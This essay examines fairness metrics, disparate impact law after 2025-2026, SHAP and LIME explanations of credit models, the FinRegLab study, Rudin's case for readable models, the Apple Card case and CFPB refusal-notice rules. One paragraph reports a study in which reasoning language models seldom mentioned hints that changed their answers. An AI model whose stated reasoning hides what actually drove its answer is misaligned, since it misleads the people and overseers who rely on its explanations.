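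The law is more explicit about hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. These are the two techniques Nissani describes. An employer might argue that a program that ranks résumés is not a test, but relying on that argument would be risky.

The legal risk has grown in 2026. The new federal credit rule also restricts special programs that lenders use to direct credit to people based on characteristics such as race or sex, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. In June the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer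 cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense, and advises them to review any program that gives an advantage based on a protected trait.

A better way for a lender to reduce disparate impact is to train many models with different inputs and settings, then choose one that is about as accurate as the original but has a smaller gap between groups. Two models can each be right about 1,300 of the 1,500 applicants but wrong about different people, so one might have a ratio of 0.74 and the other 0.82. The lender uses group membership to compare the models before putting one into use. The chosen model then scores everyone by the same rule, without using an applicant's group as an input. FinRegLab and Stanford researchers have tested software for such searches on lending data.

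The search works because models are imperfect. It would not help the lender with the perfect model, since any alternative would be less accurate. It also carries legal risk, because the lender still picks a model partly for its effect on a protected group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. But the Court left employers room to consider such effects when designing a test, before anyone takes it. A search during development fits that exception far better than adjusting the scores of people who have already applied.

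### Disparate impact rules after 2025 and 2026

Lenders have searched for such alternatives partly because ignoring one could make them liable for disparate impact. At the federal level, much of that pressure is now gone. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC, a consumer law organization. In July 2026 a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule ended the effects test for credit, though the ban on disparate treatment remains. The bureau concluded that the credit law's "statutory language does not authorize disparate-impact liability", according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*.

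The bureau told Congress that spring, before the rule took effect, that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Models seldom leave such evidence. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

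Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact still applies to home mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and to other lending under the laws of some states, such as New Jersey. The federal change matters most for credit cards, personal loans, many car loans and some business credit. Two civil rights and community groups sued over the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organization representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such case.

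In hiring, disparate impact has a firmer basis because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley has. But the EEOC plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule and tell employers how to show that a selection method is job-related. National Law Review reported that the agency planned to take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and quoted it as saying that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The plan had gone to the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

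The commission has also voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Without those counts, officials would find it harder to spot a disparity.

For a US company in late 2026, adjusting scores by group therefore carries more legal risk than it did when Wenchel spoke, and ignoring a gap between groups often carries less.

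### Objections to fairness as a target

Kasy argues that most fairness measures protect the company's interests rather than those of disadvantaged people. They permit a company to treat groups unequally as long as the difference reflects how much each person contributes to its goal, which is usually profit. The perfect lender, for example, satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity because its error rates are zero in both groups and everyone it approves repays. It also maximizes profit, and it refuses 40% of group B but only 20% of group A. More generally, Kasy proves that the closer a company comes to the profit it could make with perfect knowledge, the smaller the gaps on these measures must be.

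Kasy would instead ask how decisions affect people's welfare, with more weight on those who are worse off. This would distinguish cases that the four-fifths rule treats the same. The 20 extra borrowers in B might be worse off after defaulting, while the 50 people refused in A would miss out on loans they could have repaid. But a lender sees repayments and rarely learns how a loan affected someone's life, so it would struggle to monitor welfare every week.

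Real companies' knowledge is also far from perfect. The two FICO credit models that Modarres and colleagues trained misclassified 27% of test applicants. When models make that many mistakes, comparing error rates can reveal people whom a model wrongly refuses, and correcting those refusals may help both them and the lender. Kasy accepts that bias is worth studying as one cause of inequality. He also says demographic parity is not subject to the criticism that fairness measures merely restate the profit motive, although he doesn't think equal approval rates guarantee equal welfare.

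Narayanan's objection contradicts Wenchel's statement more directly. He argues that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics, and "they should never be treated as constraints to be satisfied". A model can meet the constraint and still be useless or harmful. Narayanan describes a hiring tool that scored the same video interview much higher after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Vendors advertise that such tools have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its tool predicts job performance. The lender in the example would also pass a bias audit if it approved 70% of applicants at random. Its approval and error rates would be equal across groups, but 40% of its borrowers in B would default.

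Narayanan adds that no formula can settle how large a gap society should accept. In 2016 Amazon chose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and white residents of the cities involved were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in one of those neighborhoods. He thinks democratic debate should settle how far a company should make up for a history of segregation. That view leaves little room for each of Arthur's customers to choose its own answer.

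The best reply comes from Narayanan's own examples. Facebook changed how it targeted advertisements, Amazon dropped its résumé program, and a British police force revised a tool that flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. He thinks such successes are few and credits them to public scrutiny and legal pressure, but that pressure depended on someone having measured a gap.

Measuring an unfair outcome can also lead to a better fix than adjusting the scores. Kasy cites a hospital program that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. It predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, but cost also depends on income and insurance. Adding points for Black patients would have narrowed the gap, but the program would still have predicted cost instead of illness. Training it to predict illness addresses the cause of the gap without requiring anyone to be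 treated differently by race.

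## Explaining the decisions of complex models

In 2022 Wenchel illustrated explainability with a medical example. As TechCrunch paraphrased it, one person's high blood pressure may come from diet, which the person can change, while another's may be hereditary and need medication. The two patients need different explanations for the same reading, as do two loan applicants with the same score. A list of the inputs that matter most across all applicants, which FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* calls a global explanation, does not show why the lender refused either of them. Each applicant needs a local explanation, which covers a single decision.

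The comparison is imperfect because diet and heredity are causes of a person's blood pressure, whereas explanation software describes how a model used its inputs. If a model predicts heart attacks from age and blood pressure alone, the software will attribute both patients' predictions to blood pressure, and their doctor still won't know which one needs the medication.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

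A common way to explain a single decision uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. For a model, the inputs are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

The calculation starts from the average and reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, noting how far each one moves the score. Because the movement can depend on which inputs came earlier, the calculation repeats this for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is its average movement over all the orders. For input i out of n inputs:

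φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's average score when only the inputs in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in that score when input i is also known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The values for all the inputs add up to the applicant's score minus the model's average score.

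Take an invented credit score with an average of 620 and a cutoff of 600, in which each input simply adds or subtracts points:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 620 | 620 |
| Card use | −50 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −70 |
| Income | +5 | 0 |
| Final score | 545 | 545 |

The order makes no difference in a score like this, so the Shapley values are the points in the table. The lender refuses both people, the first mainly for running up credit card balances and the second mainly for missing payments.

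Knowing the main reason for a refusal may not be enough to fix the problem. The first applicant would still be refused, with a score of 595, even if they brought their card use down to the average. The second would score 615 and get the loan if they had an average payment record.

### Why two correct methods can disagree

Even in this simple case, the main reason for a refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Blattner and Spiess (2023) note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that federal guidance lets a lender compare a refused applicant either with the average applicant or with people who scored at or just above the cutoff. Suppose people who barely pass have an average score of 602, with contributions of −25 from card use, +5 from missed payments and +2 from income. The first applicant scores 25 points lower than they do on card use and 35 lower on missed payments,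 so the main reason changes to missed payments, although the applicant and the model are the same.

Interactions between features make more complex models harder to explain. A model might subtract 80 points only from people who have both high card use and missed payments. Compared with someone who has neither, an applicant with both gets a Shapley value of −40 for each. This even split is a reasonable convention, but the applicant could easily take it to mean that fixing one problem would recover only 40 points, when it would recover all 80.

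Correlated inputs cause a different dispute. Suppose two inputs always match, and the model uses only the first, which lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. One version of the method fills in unknown inputs with values from random applicants, and gives the first input −50 and the second 0. Another version uses values from people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs. Knowing either input then reveals the other, so each gets −25.

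Both versions have a drawback. The first can test the model on combinations of inputs that no real person could have, such as no credit cards and a large card balance. The second can attribute a decision to an input that the model never uses, which would be hard to defend in a refusal notice.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab to test how well commercial tools handle these problems. They used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, with 652 inputs for each person. The models predicted whether an applicant would default within two years of opening a card.

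The researchers built four models. Two were relatively simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each with 44 inputs. The other two, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, used all 652 inputs. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Four also supplied their own models.

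The study hides the companies' names and changes their labels from one part to the next, so nobody outside the study can tell how Arthur's tool performed.

For 3,000 refused applicants, each tool had to identify the four inputs that contributed most to the refusal. Most tools used either SHAP or LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values because calculating them exactly over every subset of the 652 inputs is not feasible. LIME samples cases, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to cases most similar to the applicant's.

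Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. They looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model approved that person, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. They also counted how many of the four reasons two tools of the same type shared.

| | SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | LIME | Four random inputs |
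|---|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants approved, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Matching applicants approved, logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Reasons in common out of four, complex models | 1.8 | 0.3 | |
| Reasons in common out of four, logistic regression | 2.4 | 1.1 | |

Even on complex models, the best tools clearly did better than picking inputs at random, but LIME did little better. Results also depended on how a company used SHAP. Tools that ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether it helped or hurt the applicant, did worse than tools that listed only the inputs that hurt the applicant most.

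But when two good tools explained the same refusal by a complex model, fewer than half of their reasons matched. Some of the mismatches were between near-duplicates, such as payments 60 and 90 days late. When the researchers grouped inputs by type of information, the overlap rose from 1.8 to about 2.3. However, broader groups make matches more likely for any tool, and LIME's overlap also rose.

In another test, the researchers changed the four named inputs, in the applicant's favor where possible. For the complex models, changing the inputs that SHAP ranked as most harmful lowered the predicted chance of default by an average of 4 percentage points. This got 13% of the refused applicants approved, compared with 2% when the inputs were chosen at random. The models use hundreds of inputs, so changing four seldom changes the decision.

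Although the law does not require it, the companies then tried to find changes that would get each person approved within a year. Their suggestions worked for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression, with an average of eight changes each, but for only 36% under XGBoost, with an average of 62. One tool reached 98%, but it proposed 235 changes per person, more than any borrower could make. Many suggestions also went beyond any change the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

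This is the same problem as in the blood pressure example. Blattner and Spiess conclude that such advice requires knowing how a person's behavior causes the inputs to change, which credit records alone can't show. They also couldn't test the last step in a real refusal, when a lender turns technical inputs into reasons a customer can read, because the credit bureau required them to hide some of the inputs' names.

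### Fairer models without an explanation first

In a 2017 interview, while still at Capital One, Wenchel treated explaining decisions and keeping them free of bias as nearly one task. The study's fairness results suggest that the two are more separate than that. The researchers compared Black and Hispanic applicants, whom they identified from names and addresses, with non-Hispanic white applicants. Some companies looked for the inputs that contributed most to the gap between the groups and recommended deleting them. Deleting those inputs generally did little for fairness and made the models less accurate.

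Automated searches for alternative models worked better. With a cutoff at a 20% chance of default, the starting XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.72. The fairest alternatives from three automated methods raised the minority approval rate by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points and the white rate by 2, 0 and 8, which would put all three ratios above 0.8. But they also approved more people who would default, and the rate of mistaken approvals among minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 points.

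FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) notes that the strongest methods did not necessarily depend on explaining the model first. A lender can therefore reduce a gap it doesn't fully understand, but it would still need to explain its decisions to the people it refuses.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks companies should avoid the problem by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argued for models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. An explanation produced afterwards can't match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, the company could use the explanation instead of the model. Some explanations must therefore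 be wrong, and a refused applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

Rudin also argued that readable models are not usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful records, as credit histories do. The two equally accurate models that Modarres and colleagues trained on the FICO data fit that claim. On the same data, Rudin's group built a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

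The gap in accuracy between the complex and simple models was larger in Blattner and Spiess's tests. Given a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted and another who repaid, XGBoost rated the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, and the logistic regression did so 82% of the time. A lender with many thousands of customers would care about that difference.

This comparison probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The researchers chose the 44 inputs automatically and spent less time refining their models than a lender would. One company submitted a model with only 20 inputs, designed to be easier to interpret. The study doesn't identify that model's score, but the weakest of the six company models got 84 of 100 pairs right. The 20-input model therefore beat the logistic regression by at least two pairs in 100 and trailed XGBoost by at most three.

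People who prefer to explain complex models reply that after-the-fact methods can provide enough transparency with little loss of accuracy, a possibility that FinRegLab also raises. Greater accuracy can also help applicants. In the study, the ratio of minority to white approval rates was 0.66 for the logistic regression, 0.73 for XGBoost and 0.81 for the larger neural network, with cutoffs set to give the same predicted default rate. Even a model with 44 weights is only partly readable, because the lender still has to reduce the weights to a few reasons, and good tools disagreed about those as well.

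As a compromise, one company constrained its XGBoost model so that increasing a given input could move the predicted risk in only one direction. More missed payments, for example, could never lower an applicant's predicted risk. This constraint rules out some of the strangest explanations while keeping much of the model's flexibility.

Rudin's argument doesn't prove that every complex model is unacceptable, but it is a good reason for lenders to have to justify using one. A lender should try a carefully built readable model first, and use an opaque one only if the lender can show what the extra accuracy is worth to applicants.

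*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) addresses cases in which even exactly calculated SHAP values give a misleading ranking of a model's inputs, and proposes a new definition that avoids all the known cases. These cases show that the flaw exists, but not how often a lender would encounter it.

Language models can also explain their own answers in fluent prose. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested these explanations by adding hints about the answers to test questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but a lender should not assume that a language model's stated reason for refusing a loan is the real one.

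### The Apple Card dispute

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap with his own wife. Many people took the cases as evidence that the algorithm discriminated against women. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

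The New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) and found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through disparate impact. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

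The bank could also explain its decision in every complaint the regulator asked about, citing factors such as debt, income and missed payments. It had not given those explanations to the customers. The law required reasons for a refusal but not for a low limit, and people who wanted a higher limit had to wait six months to appeal. The regulator criticized the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

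The regulator did not find that the bank had discriminated, but the bank had failed to explain its decisions. Monitoring approval rates would not have caught that failure, and an honest explanation would not make a refusal based on zip code fair.

The findings do not settle whether credit scoring is fair to women, because comparing men and women with equivalent credit records can't show whether those records reflect past disadvantage. The regulator said unequal access to credit remained a systemic problem. Still, a clear explanation on the first day might have spared the bank much of the dispute. The bank and Apple later began giving some refused applicants step-by-step advice on how to qualify. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

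### What regulators have said about reasons for refusal

Congress wanted refusal notices to teach rejected applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient", according to the legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The resulting duty is narrower, because a lender must give its principal reasons, normally no more than four, but need not tell applicants how to get approved next time.

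The CFPB applied this duty to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to Blattner and Spiess, the circular reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of their explanation methods, especially those that only approximate a model. It did not specify how. A note on the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* goes further, stating that the law does not let lenders use technology "for which they cannot provide accurate reasons". In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB stressed that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender can't simply choose the closest reason on a standard form.

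The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. The bureau's stated reason was a general policy against issuing guidance. As NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out, the bureau did not dispute the content of any of them.

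The CFPB may have replaced the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, telling lenders that an "uninterpretable" model does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. But the number and message are so close to those of 2022-03 that the article may have confused the two.

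The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation under it, not from either circular, so in late 2026 a lender that uses a neural network must still give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed an explicit federal reminder to check that the explanation tool works. Lenders still have good reason to check, because some of the tools that Blattner and Spiess tested did little better than chance on complex models.
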